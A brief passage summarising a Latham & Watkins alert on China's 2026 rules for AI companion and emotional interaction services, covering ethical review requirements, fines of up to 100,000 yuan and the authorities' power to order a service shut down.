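Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes separate rules from March 2026 that require expert ethical review for certain high-risk AI activities affecting behaviour, emotions or health. These rules might cover a system that changes mood without imitating a person. The penalties under the Measures are light. If no other law sets a penalty, a provider that refuses to correct a violation can be fined up to 100,000 yuan (about US$15,000), or twice that if someone's life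 or health has suffered. But the authorities can also order the provider to shut the service down.
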